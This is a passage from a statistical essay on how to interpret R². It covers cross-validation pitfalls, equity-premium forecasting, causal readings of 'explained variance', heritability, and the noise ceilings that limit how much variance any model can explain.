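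The figure covers the 15 of 36 labs that found a statistically significant difference. Each lab's model has one predictor, whether the ticket was free. The median R² is 0.051 in-sample and −0.128 with 10-fold cross-validation. The paper attributes the gap to overfitting and calls the in-sample values overly optimistic.

In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Simmons (2026) found this puzzling because a model with one yes-or-no predictor has very little room to overfit. He reran the original code and looked at the lab with the lowest value, Koç University in Istanbul, which had 113 participants and a cross-validated R² of −0.88. Most of that came from one of the 10 folds, which had an R² of −8.077.

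The model for that fold predicted a rating of 6.39 for a free ticket and 1.19 more for a paid one. This was similar to the model for another fold, which predicted 6.66 and 1.15 more and had an R² of 0.019. The R² values differed because of the test cases. The bad fold had 11 people, who all gave ratings of 7 or higher, and most gave a 9. The calculation used their mean of 8.73 as the baseline, rather than the training mean of 6.91.

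Simmons's figures are enough to estimate the fold's R² with the training mean as the baseline. The 11 ratings were probably nine 9s, an 8 and a 7, which do average 8.73. Their squared distances from that mean add up to about 4.2, so an R² of −8.077 implies that the model's squared errors came to about 38. The ratings' squared distances from the training mean add up to about 40.5, so the R² would have been about 0.06.

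Fold size therefore has a large effect on cross-validated R². With three folds of 37 or 38 people instead of 10 folds of 11 or 12, the Koç University value rises from −0.88 to 0.027, and most of the 15 labs have a positive R². The models seem to improve even though each is trained on less data, because larger test folds are less likely to have an unusual mean. Thirteen of the labs had fewer than 300 participants. In the two larger samples, cross-validated and in-sample R² were similar with either number of folds.

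The paper had also calculated R² separately for each fold and averaged the results. Simmons argues for pooling the squared errors from all folds and calculating R² once. Pooling raises the lowest value from −0.881 to −0.151 and the median from −0.128 to −0.031. Hawinkel and colleagues support this advice with simulations in which the true held-out R² was known. The pooled estimate was unbiased for a model with one predictor. Averaging over folds with the test mean as the baseline gave erratic values that were far too low in small samples, and some of the bias remained with 100 cases.

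When outcomes are normally distributed, this bias gives a forecaster who always predicts the true population mean an average R² of −1/(m − 3) over folds of m cases. For folds of 11 that is −0.125, almost the same as the median in the figure, even though the forecaster has fitted nothing and so cannot have overfitted.

Simmons tested for overfitting directly by comparing the size of the errors in and out of sample, which were nearly identical in all 15 labs. The mean absolute error was slightly larger out of sample, by at most 0.06 points on the nine-point scale. The RMSE was slightly smaller out of sample in 13 labs. This can't be a real advantage, because the pooled squared errors from cross-validation are never smaller than those of a least-squares fit to all the data. The difference probably comes from averaging the RMSE over small folds, since an average of square roots is lower than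 the square root of the average.

The in-sample values are also too high for a reason that cross-validation cannot fix. The figure shows only labs with significant results, which tend to be those where chance enlarged the effect. Across all 36 labs, the median difference between the groups was 0.31 standard deviations. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to an R² of about 0.02, less than half the figure's median of 0.051. Cross-validation holds out people from the same selected labs, so the selection affects both the training and test folds.

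Even a pooled R² can be imprecise when the sample is small. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted five traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. The pooled R² was 0.72 for the width of one leaf, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.86. For the number of leaves it was 0.19, but the interval ran from −0.30 to 0.67, so the model might predict this trait quite well or do much worse than predicting the mean. Papers usually report the estimate without the interval.

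### Two programs, two answers

Simmons traced the averaging to scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning package that calculates R² separately for each fold, with the test mean as the baseline. The equivalent package for the R language, caret, squares the correlation between predictions and outcomes in each fold, so its values can't be negative, even for a model that slopes the wrong way, such as the rule 5.8 − 0.6x in the first section.

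Small folds push the two calculations in opposite directions. If the predictions have nothing to do with the outcomes, the squared correlation in a fold of m cases averages 1/(m − 1), which is 0.10 for folds of 11. A researcher using caret could report that a useless model explains 10% of the variance in new data, while a colleague using scikit-learn got a value below zero for the same model. A paper that reports a cross-validated R² therefore needs to give the formula, the baseline, the size of the folds, and whether the authors pooled the folds or averaged across them.

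### Forecasting the stock market

Finance has the longest experience with held-out R². Economists have tried for a century to predict the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the interest rate on safe short-term loans. By the early 2000s, many of them believed that measures such as dividends relative to share prices could predict it. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors with data up to 2005. For each year, they fitted a regression to earlier data only, made a forecast, and compared it with the historical mean.

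| Predictor | In-sample | Held-out, all years | Held-out, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to price | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings relative to price | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book value relative to market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Shares as a fraction of new securities | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

The figures are adjusted R² for annual forecasts. Only the last predictor beat the historical mean over the whole period, and it did so because of the oil crisis of 1973–75. A regression with all the predictors had the highest in-sample value of any ordinary forecast, 13.8%, but its held-out value was −139%. Its first forecasts used only 20 years of data to estimate more than a dozen coefficients, and Tipton's formula predicts the worst results in that situation.

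One measure, based on consumption relative to wealth and income, seemed to be an exception, with a held-out R² of 16.8%. But it used coefficients estimated from the whole period, including years after each forecast. When Welch and Goyal recalculated the measure using only data available at the time, R² fell to −4.3%.

Critics replied that held-out tests are weak because they use less data to estimate each regression. An early draft by Campbell and Thompson, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, showed that even a variable that truly predicts returns with a stable coefficient is quite likely to do badly out of sample for long periods. Welch and Goyal answered that estimation error should hurt the early forecasts most, because those regressions had the least data. But the predictors performed well early and badly after the mid-1970s, which suggests that the relationships had changed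 or had never existed.

### Why an R² below 1% can pay

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, responded to this challenge with monthly forecasts. They pointed out that investors would not follow a regression blindly. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to prices, which should predict high returns, but the estimated coefficient was negative. They therefore replaced any coefficient with the wrong sign, and any negative forecast, with zero. With these restrictions, many predictors beat the historical mean, though only slightly. For a 10-year average of earnings relative to price, the monthly held-out R² was 0.43%.

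An R² of 0.43% reduces the typical forecast error by about 0.2%, which sounds worthless. To judge its value, Campbell and Thompson considered an investor who weighs average return against variance. Without a forecast, the investor always keeps the same share of money in stocks. With one, the investor holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low. If S is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return on stocks divided by its standard deviation, the forecast raises the investor's average excess return by the proportion

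[R² / (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) / S²]

When both quantities are small, this is close to R²/S². The monthly Sharpe ratio since 1871 was 0.108, so S² was about 1.2% and R²/S² is about 0.43/1.2, or 36%. An R² of 0.43% and the reward for owning stocks at all are both small compared with the variance of monthly returns. A small advantage adds up over many months, as it does over many at-bats for Abelson's batters.

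Part of the extra return compensates for extra risk, and the calculation ignores trading costs. When Campbell and Thompson accounted for risk and limits on borrowing, they found that investors would often have paid at least half a percent of their money a year for the forecasts. They also used the formula to warn that a predictor with a high monthly R² would make investors so rich that researchers should suspect a mistake.

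Welch and Goyal tested these restrictions on data that began in 1927 instead of 1871. Many predictors improved, but of the 11 that were significant in-sample, seven still had a negative adjusted R² out of sample. One of the seven was the 10-year earnings measure, and an investor who used it would have done worse than one who used the historical mean. Whether it beat the mean therefore depended on how much early data the forecasts included.

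Researchers also have a reason not to read too much into small negative values. Campbell and Thompson note that if returns are unpredictable, the expected held-out R² is below zero, because the regression has to estimate an extra coefficient. A value of exactly zero is then weak evidence that the predictor works. This matters to a researcher asking whether returns are predictable, though an investor deciding whether to use the forecasts can ignore it.

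### Return forecasting since 2024

The dispute has continued with newer predictors. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested the original 17 variables and 29 more from later papers, using data through 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A few still worked reasonably well. Researchers continue to propose new predictors, and *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) reports one that beats the historical average.

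Other researchers have used much larger models. In 2024 Kelly and colleagues reported a "virtue of complexity", meaning that their forecasts improved as they expanded a few standard predictors into thousands of random curved transformations. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain this differently. They fitted models with up to 12,000 of these transformations to as little as 12 months of returns. The held-out errors peaked when the number of transformations equalled the number of months, then fell as more were added.

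The historical average was more accurate at every model size, even though the results look like learning. When a model has more terms than there are months of training data, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest coefficients. Guo and colleagues prove that if the predictors contain no information, the error of such a model falls towards that of the historical average as the model grows. The best penalty on the coefficients in that case is infinite, which turns the model into the historical average.

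Guo and colleagues also argue that the original model succeeded because it left out the intercept. The transformed predictors did not average zero, so the model could combine them to approximate the historical mean. When Guo and colleagues centred the predictors, the model's forecasting power vanished. Their proof assumes independent errors, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for financial data, and losing to the average does not prove that no signal exists. But a fall in held-out error as a model grows is evidence of a signal only if the error drops below the baseline's.

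Some recent results are positive. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* reports an average R² of 4.1% against the historical mean for 17 industry portfolios, using a method that adapts to changing conditions. The R² was 11.5% in the 2001 recession and −1.9% in the 1990 recession. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from 13 predictors and obtained a monthly R² of up to 5.41% on data for 1996–2019. Campbell and Thompson's warning applies here, because by their formula, with the long-run Sharpe ratio, an R² of 5.41% would multiply an investor's average excess return by about six. The gains shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024.

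Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, had ChatGPT-3.5 classify front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* as good or bad news for the stock market, then used each month's share of good news to forecast the next month's return. Held-out R² was 1.17% for 2006–2022. They estimate that the forecasts were worth 4.92% a year to a moderately cautious investor, or 3.55% after trading costs. The share of bad news did not predict returns, and neither did headlines classified by the Chinese model DeepSeek.

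The regressions used only past returns, but ChatGPT-3.5 was trained on text written up to September 2021, so it may have known how the events in most of the headlines turned out. Chen and colleagues reply that the model only interprets language, whose meaning changes little over time, and that weekly forecasts were about as good after September 2021 as before. That later period, about 15 months long, is the only part of the test in which the model could not have known the future.

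## Whether "explained" means caused

Many researchers use "explained variance" as a technical term for variation that a model can predict. Others object that the word "explained" leads readers to infer a cause, which R² cannot establish. An investor can profit from a forecast without knowing why it works, as long as the predictor and the market keep moving together, but a health department that wants to reduce deaths needs to know what causes them.

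### Deaths in Chicago

Shalizi argues for the second view in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012), using daily non-accidental deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000. One model predicts deaths from the date alone, using a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that follows the slower rises and falls but not the day-to-day jumps. Its RMSE is just over 12 deaths a day. Its R² is 0.35 as a squared correlation and 0.33 as a ratio of variances. The two values differ because the curve is not an ordinary least-squares line.

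Another model leaves out the date and uses four-day averages of sulphur dioxide, particulate pollution, temperature and ozone. Its R² is 0.27, and its predictions rise and fall with the first model's, so pollution and temperature can predict most of what the date predicted. Adding the date to this model raises R² to 0.30.

Shalizi thinks it is sensible to say that temperature and pollution help explain deaths, but absurd to say that the date explains 3% of the variance. R² is calculated the same way for all these predictors. An astrologer could even claim that temperature and pollution merely stand in for the position of Mars. We can reject that claim using what we know about heat, lungs and planets, but not using R².

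The figures also show that predictors do not each own a separate share of the variance. The date's 0.33 and the other predictors' 0.27 would add up to 0.60, but the combined model reaches only 0.30, because cold weather and winter dates carry much of the same information. (Adding a predictor to a least-squares model could not leave it below the date's own 0.33, but smoothing methods can choose a different amount of smoothing for each model.)

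Shalizi suggests saying "variance retained" instead, since a fitted curve smooths away some of the variation and keeps the rest. This phrase doesn't suggest a cause, but a model can retain variance and still predict badly. For the five points in the first section, the rule 5.8 − 0.6x retains 60% of the variance even though it slopes in the wrong direction. "Reduction in squared error" is clumsier, but it is accurate for any model.

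### The same R² in both directions

R² in a straight-line regression with two variables is the same whichever one the researcher predicts, even though a cause and its effect have different roles. Shalizi considers this enough to show that a high R² does not mean one variable explains the other. For example, the number of people wearing T-shirts in Chicago might help predict the number of deaths, and deaths would then predict T-shirts equally well.

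With curves or more flexible models, R² can change depending on which variable is used to predict the other, but the higher value does not identify the cause. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a gambler stakes £1 or £2, and a second toss decides whether the gambler wins or loses that amount. The stake explains none of the variance in the result, because the average result is zero for both stakes. The result explains all of the variance in the stake, because the amount won or lost equals the stake. Yet the stake helps cause the result, which has no effect on the stake.

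### O'Hara's defence of the word

Bob O'Hara replied to Shalizi in *Of Variance Interpreted* (2012). On a strict reading of a regression, changing the predictor would change the outcome, so changing Chicago's calendars from Sunday to Wednesday should affect the number of deaths. O'Hara says researchers usually mean something weaker, that the predictor stands in for a cause. In bird studies, for example, the length of a leg bone often stands in for body size. Similarly, the date can stand in for traffic, because more people drive on weekdays.

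On this weaker reading, O'Hara sees nothing wrong with saying that the date explains variation in deaths. He thinks everyone knows what the phrase means, and that if statisticians banned it, most people would remember the ban but not the reason for it.

This defends the phrase for readers who already know what the predictor stands for. They can't learn that from R², because a proxy for a cause, a consequence of the outcome and an unrelated random walk can all produce the same value. O'Hara also says that regression has a direction, since we use X to explain Y and not the reverse, but the researcher sets that direction by choosing what to predict.

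O'Hara's own wording shows how easily a writer can confuse the two readings. He begins by saying that X explains Y in the sense that we can calculate part of Y from X, but then adds that if we change X, we will see a corresponding change in Y, which is the strict reading. He offers no evidence that other readers avoid the same step.

### When the model with the higher R² is worse

The difference matters when researchers choose between models. King gives the example of a study of how oil prices affect public opinion. Adding television coverage to the model raises R², but if high prices affect opinion partly through that coverage, holding it constant removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

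Suppose a one-unit rise in the oil price increases coverage by one unit. The price rise also increases public concern about energy by 0.2 directly, and each unit of coverage increases concern by 0.5. The full effect is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. If the price, the unrelated influences on coverage, and the unrelated influences on concern each have a variance of 1, a large sample would give these results.

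| Predictors of concern | Coefficient of oil price | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Oil price and television coverage | 0.2 | 0.43 |

The second model predicts concern better, but a researcher who used it to estimate the full effect of oil prices would miss more than two-thirds of that effect.

Now suppose the extra predictor is the severity of a war that raises oil prices and also worries the public directly. The table could be the same, but 0.2 would be the correct effect, because the 0.7 would include worry that the war caused directly. The researcher can't use the data or R² to tell which situation holds, and has to know whether oil prices affect the extra predictor or the extra predictor affects oil prices.

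King's opposite example is a large randomized experiment with an R² of only 0.03. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so the difference between their average outcomes is a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. With 5,000 people in each group, an R² of 0.03 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.39. The other 97% of the variance comes from differences between people within each group, which make individual outcomes hard to predict but do not bias the estimate.

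If the treatment affects everyone equally, we can even say that it causes 3% of the variance. But the percentage does not measure the size of the effect. If the researchers had treated 10% of the participants instead of half, the same treatment would explain only about 1.1%, because the predictor would vary less.

### Accurate predictions that miss a treatment effect

*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) examines experiments in which a model's predictions replace the measured outcome. To study cash payments to poor households, for example, researchers might survey some people about their spending, train a model to predict spending from mobile phone records, and apply it to everyone in the experiment. This costs much less than surveying everyone. But Reich cites a study of cash payments in Togo that found an effect in the measured outcomes and none in the predicted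 ones.

Reich divides a person's outcome at a given time into four parts:

outcome = overall average + lasting personal difference + treatment effect + temporary fluctuation

A model may capture a different fraction of each part. If it captures half of the treatment effect, the estimate from an experiment that relies on its predictions will average half of the true effect.

In Reich's simulations, the standard deviation is 1,400 for the lasting differences and 600 for the temporary fluctuations, and the treatment effect is 200. A model that perfectly captured the lasting differences and nothing else would have an R² of 0.84 among untreated people but estimate a treatment effect of zero. Such a model might identify people who live in wealthy areas, for example, but a cash payment does not change where they live. A model that captured only the fluctuations and the treatment effect would have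 an R² of 0.16 and recover the full 200. Across many simulated models, Reich found that overall R² was only very weakly related to how much of the effect the predictions recovered.

Researchers usually can't measure what fraction of a treatment effect a model captures, because that requires the large experiment with real outcomes that they were trying to avoid. Reich proposes measuring some untreated people twice and regressing the change in their predictions on the change in their actual outcomes. The slope estimates how much temporary fluctuation the model captures. Reich recommends choosing the model with the highest slope, even if another has a higher R², because a model that responds to ordinary changes in people's lives is more likely to respond to a treatment.

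This link is a conjecture. Reich's simulations use synthetic data, so they cannot show whether it holds in practice. Phone records might reveal the loss of a job but miss a payment that a family spends on a new roof. Survey errors would also lower the slope, because phone records cannot predict reported changes in spending that did not happen.

### How twin studies estimate heritability

The dispute over shares of variance and causes has mattered most in genetics. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that is due to genetic differences within a population. In its broadest sense, it is a population R² with a person's complete set of genes as X. Lang's example in the first section used identical twins who grew up apart to estimate it. The more common method uses twins who grew up together and doesn't require examining their genes.

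The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* explains the reasoning. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins share a home. If A is the share of variance due to genes and C is the share due to the common environment, the correlation should be A + C for identical twins and A/2 + C for fraternal twins. Subtracting one from the other removes C, so

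A = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

In the encyclopedia's example, the correlations for height are 0.95 and 0.55. A is then 2 × (0.95 − 0.55), or 80%. C is 15%, and the remaining 5% comes from influences the twins do not share.

The method assumes that genetic effects add together, and that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike, the formula counts some of that similarity as genetic. Estimates based on DNA are usually lower. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives a DNA-based estimate of 45% for height, compared with 70–80% from twins. For behavioural problems, the estimates are 6% and 58%. These gaps do not measure the error in the twin estimates, because DNA studies can miss the effects of rare genetic variants.

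### Why heritability changes with the environment

Even a perfect estimate of heritability would not measure how strongly genes affect a trait, because heritability also depends on how much environments differ. If genes and environments each contribute a variance of 50, heritability is 50%. If schools and diets become more equal and the environmental variance falls to 10, heritability rises to 50/60, or 83%, although the genes' effects haven't changed.

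In *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026) studied Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935. From the earliest births to the latest, the rate of death from outside causes such as accidents and infections fell to about a third of its initial level, while the heritability of lifespan roughly doubled. The size of the increase is uncertain because the study divided only 1,042 pairs into three periods.

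The 50% in their title comes from a simulated population in which nobody dies of outside causes. Estimates from the actual twins range from 23% to 35%. In *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, the blogger dynomight objects that the higher figure describes a hypothetical world, and estimates 35–45% at modern death rates from the study's graphs. *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability*, a preprint, argues that the simulation also wrongly counts some inherited vulnerability to outside causes as part of ageing.

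Better conditions can also change which genes matter. Freese (2006) points out that as treatments improve, genes that directly cause a disease may account for less of the variation in health, and genes that influence who gets the full benefit of treatment may account for more.

### Lewontin's argument about interacting causes

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that IQ was about 80% heritable and that environmental differences therefore could not account for the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. But heritability is a share of the variance within one population, so it cannot explain why two populations differ, especially if they live in different conditions.

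The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), objected to the whole method of dividing variance among causes. He pointed out that a trait can be 100% heritable and still change completely when the environment changes. The inherited disorder phenylketonuria, for example, causes severe intellectual disability on a normal diet, but a special diet largely prevents the disability.

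Lewontin compared genes and environments to two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each one built. In the same way, nobody can say how many centimetres of a person's height come from genes. Researchers instead divide the variance in people's heights into genetic and environmental parts, but Lewontin argued that this answers a different question.

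Lu and Bourrat (2022) illustrate the problem with an invented example in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*. Equal numbers of plants of two genetic types grow in three environments, and the table gives their heights.

| Type | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
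| Average | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

The total variance is 49.7. The difference between the two types' averages accounts for 25 of this, or 50%, and the differences between the environments' averages account for 0.7, or about 1%. The other 24 is interaction, which means the effect of the environment depends on the type of plant.

Moving a type A plant from environment 1 to environment 3 triples its height, while the same move halves the height of a type B plant. These effects almost cancel out in the averages, which is why the 1% makes the environment look irrelevant.

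The 1% is also a poor guide to what would happen if all the plants grew in the same environment. Their variance would be 121 in environment 1, 25 in environment 2 and 1 in environment 3. R² correctly implies the average of these, 49, which is the variance that remains on average once the environment is known. But moving all the plants to environment 1 would more than double the variance, even though it removes one of the sources of variance. Lewontin emphasized this possibility.

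The genetic share depends just as much on where the plants grow. It is 87% if they grow only in environments 1 and 2, but 30% if only in 2 and 3.

Lewontin cited data on the survival of fruit fly larvae from different genetic lines at three temperatures. Many lines changed rank as the temperature changed. Researchers cannot run the same test for complex human traits, because they cannot raise the same person in several environments.

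A genetic share can also include effects that most people would call social. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the victims earn less. An analysis of variance would count this as heritability of economic success, even though ending the discrimination would remove the effect. The philosopher Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, argues that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes.

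### What a share of variance can still describe

Lewontin accepted an exception for cases where genetic and environmental effects simply add up, so that the difference between two types is the same in every environment. Lu and Bourrat give a second example in which type B plants are always 10 units taller than type A plants. Genetic differences account for 25 of a total variance of 41.7, or 60%. Replacing all the plants with a single type would reduce the variance by 60%, whichever type was used.

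For the interacting plants in the table, the reduction would be 66% if all the plants were type A and 34% if they were all type B. The heritability of 50% is the average of these two figures, so it does not predict the result of either change.

Lu and Bourrat reply to Lewontin that it is still legitimate to ask how much of the variation in a particular population its existing genetic differences account for. The answer would differ in another population, just as average height would. This defends heritability as a description of present conditions, but interpreting that share of variation causally also requires assuming that genetic and environmental effects add together and that genes are not linked to environments, as they are when employers discriminate by skin colour.

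Breeders predict the results of selection with a narrower form of heritability, which counts only additive genetic effects. If this heritability is 40% and the plants chosen as parents average 10 cm taller than their generation as a whole, their offspring should average about 4 cm taller than that generation, provided they grow in similar conditions.

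## What R² could have been reached

The breeders' heritability also limits how well anyone can predict a plant's height from its genes. If additive genetic effects account for 40% of the variance and growing conditions are unrelated to genes, a formula that adds up the effects of genes cannot have a population R² above 0.4. An R² of 0.2 would then be half the maximum, but it would be a very poor result if the predictors determined the outcome almost completely.

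*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about accuracy. Being right 55% of the time would be a striking success for predicting whether a share price will rise, but very weak for predicting the movement of the Earth. The paper adds that researchers can't tell from an existing model's R² how high R² could go, so they have to estimate that maximum separately.

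### Four reasons for a low value

R² can be low because the outcome is partly random, because researchers measured it or the predictors badly, because they left out important predictors, or because they had too few cases or too weak a method to learn the relationship.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, sort these reasons by what could be done about them. Like Christensen, they divide prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation that no model could predict from the recorded predictors, and learning error is a model's failure to match the true average outcome for each combination of predictor values.

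Adding cases reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding predictors reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error, as Tipton's formula shows. A linear model with 1,000 predictors and an interaction between every pair has 500,500 coefficients to estimate, while long-running surveys usually follow only a few thousand people.

The term "irreducible" misleads readers who take it to mean permanent. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has used. They reserve "irreducible" for inherent randomness and treat missing or badly measured predictors as problems that researchers could in principle fix.

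Measuring a predictor badly lowers R², much as leaving out part of the predictor would. If 30% of the variance in its recorded values is random error, the R² of a straight-line fit is 70% of what it would be with perfect measurement.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest R² any model could reach, given random variation and measurement error in the outcome. Suppose the recorded outcome has a variance of 100, of which 30 is measurement error unrelated to anything a model could use. A model that predicted every true value exactly would still have a mean squared error of 30 against the recorded values. The ceiling is therefore 1 − 30/100 = 0.7, and a model with an R² of 0.35 explains half of the variance that any model could explain.

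Other obstacles would change the maximum R². The table adds some invented ones to the example, and each row's maximum accounts for all the obstacles listed so far.

| Obstacle | Share of variance | Maximum R² | 0.35 as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error in the outcome | 30% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Chance events | 10% | 0.60 | 58% |
| Missing predictors | 15% | 0.45 | 78% |
| Too little data or a weak method | 10% | 0.35 | 100% |

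The noise ceiling is now 0.60, since no model can predict measurement error or chance. The population R² for the predictors in use is 0.45. A better algorithm or more cases could raise R² from 0.35 to at most 0.45, and new predictors could raise it further, to at most 0.60.

Measuring the outcome more accurately would raise R² even if the model stayed the same. Halving the measurement error variance to 15 would reduce the total variance to 85 and raise the model's R² to 35/85, or 0.41.

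### Measuring the outcome twice

Researchers can estimate measurement error by measuring the same people twice. If the true values have not changed, the two results differ only because of error, and half the squared difference equals, on average, the error variance. (Lang used the same calculation for pairs of twins.) If this average is 30 and single measurements have a variance of 100, the estimated ceiling on R² is 1 − 30/100 = 0.7, which is also the correlation between the first and second measurements.

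This estimate can be imprecise. With 50 people and normally distributed results, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82. An R² of 0.35 could be anywhere from 43% to 67% of the maximum, even if the 0.35 were exact. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to between 48% and 52%.

A larger sample does not help if the method counts the wrong things as error. Some students might exaggerate their grades by the same amount both times. If such exaggeration accounts for 10 of the 30 units of error variance, the repeated measurements detect only the other 20. The ceiling then appears to be 0.8, and the model seems to capture 44% of the maximum instead of 50%. If instead true values change between measurements and this adds 10 units to the apparent error, the ceiling appears to be 0.6 and the model's apparent share rises to 58%.

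Averaging several measurements raises the ceiling, as it helped with Abelson's batters. In the example, the average of four measurements has an error variance of 7.5, so the ceiling is 70/77.5, or 0.90.

### Yes-or-no outcomes with known probabilities

For a yes-or-no outcome, the highest possible R² can be calculated from each case's probability of a yes. If that probability is p, even the best prediction has an average squared error of p(1 − p). Averaging this error over all cases and dividing by the outcome's total variance gives the share of variance that must remain unexplained. The highest possible R² is one minus that share.

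In the published version of *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with two predictors, each either 0 or 1. The four combinations are equally common, and the model predicts half the sum of the predictors.

| Predictors | Model's prediction | True probability, situation A | True probability, situation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
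| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both situations, the total variance is 0.25 and the model's MSE is 0.125, so R² is 0.5. In situation A, 0.5 is the maximum because the model gives the true probabilities. In situation B, the unavoidable error is 0.045, which makes the maximum 0.82. A model that gave each predictor its own weight would reach 0.82.

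The highest possible R² can be very low for rare events. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half have a 10% chance. The total variance is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and the unavoidable error is 0.0548. A forecaster who knew every family's exact chance would have an R² of 0.028, even though one group faces five times the risk of the other.

### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure called completeness to show how much of the achievable improvement a model makes:

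completeness = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error is the lowest that any model could reach with the same predictors. Completeness is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the baseline and 1 for a model that makes the best possible use of its predictors. With squared error and the mean as the baseline, completeness equals the model's R² divided by the highest R² those predictors allow. In situation B, completeness is 0.5/0.82, or 61%.

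They tested models of human behaviour using experiments in which many people faced the same task. In one, 179 students each stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The model was cumulative prospect theory, in which people can treat gains and losses differently and overweight or underweight probabilities. The baseline prediction was each lottery's average payout.

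In another experiment, people chose one of three actions in games they had not seen before. In the model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The baseline was a random guess. In a third experiment, people invented strings of eight coin flips that would look random. The model predicted the last flip from the first seven, on the assumption that people switch between heads and tails too often. Its baseline was a 50% chance of heads.

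| Task | Error measure | Baseline | Model | Lowest possible | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | MSE | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no clearly bad action | Share of wrong guesses | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly attractive action | Share of wrong guesses | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Invented coin flips | MSE | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

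The lottery model still has a large error, mostly because people value the same lottery differently, which no model can predict from the lottery alone. Sorting people into three groups based on their other choices reduced the lowest possible error to about 55, although that test covered different people and lotteries. For the coin flips, the highest possible R² is only about 0.024, so the model's 0.003 is less trivial than it looks.

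Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table. Its prediction for each lottery is the average valuation in the training data, and its prediction for each sequence of seven flips is how often heads came next. This works only when each lottery or sequence appears many times, as their tests on smaller samples show. The last column of the table below keeps the coin-flip model's error at 0.2492.

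| Share of the data used | Lookup table's error | Apparent completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2592 | None, because the lookup table does worse than the baseline |
| 30% | 0.2479 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.2458 | 19% |
| 70% | 0.2448 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.2441 | 14% |

With few repetitions, the lookup table's averages are inaccurate, so the lowest possible error looks too high and the model looks too complete. The full dataset has about 164 strings per sequence, about 148 of them available for training, so inaccurate averages still raise the error by roughly 1/148. Correcting for this would reduce the estimate of the lowest possible error to about 0.2425 and completeness to about 11%.

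*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several studies that found economic models nearly complete, including models of risky choices and of how often people cooperate in a repeated game. But a model can also be highly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. A lookup table with unlimited data, for example, is fully complete but rules nothing out in advance.

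Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore combine completeness with a measure of restrictiveness, a model's average error on artificial data. A good theory should fit real behaviour well and most invented behaviour badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) suggests another version of completeness, based on all the predictions a theory allows, not only the best-fitting one. A theory that also allows many bad predictions gets a lower score.

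### The Fragile Families Challenge

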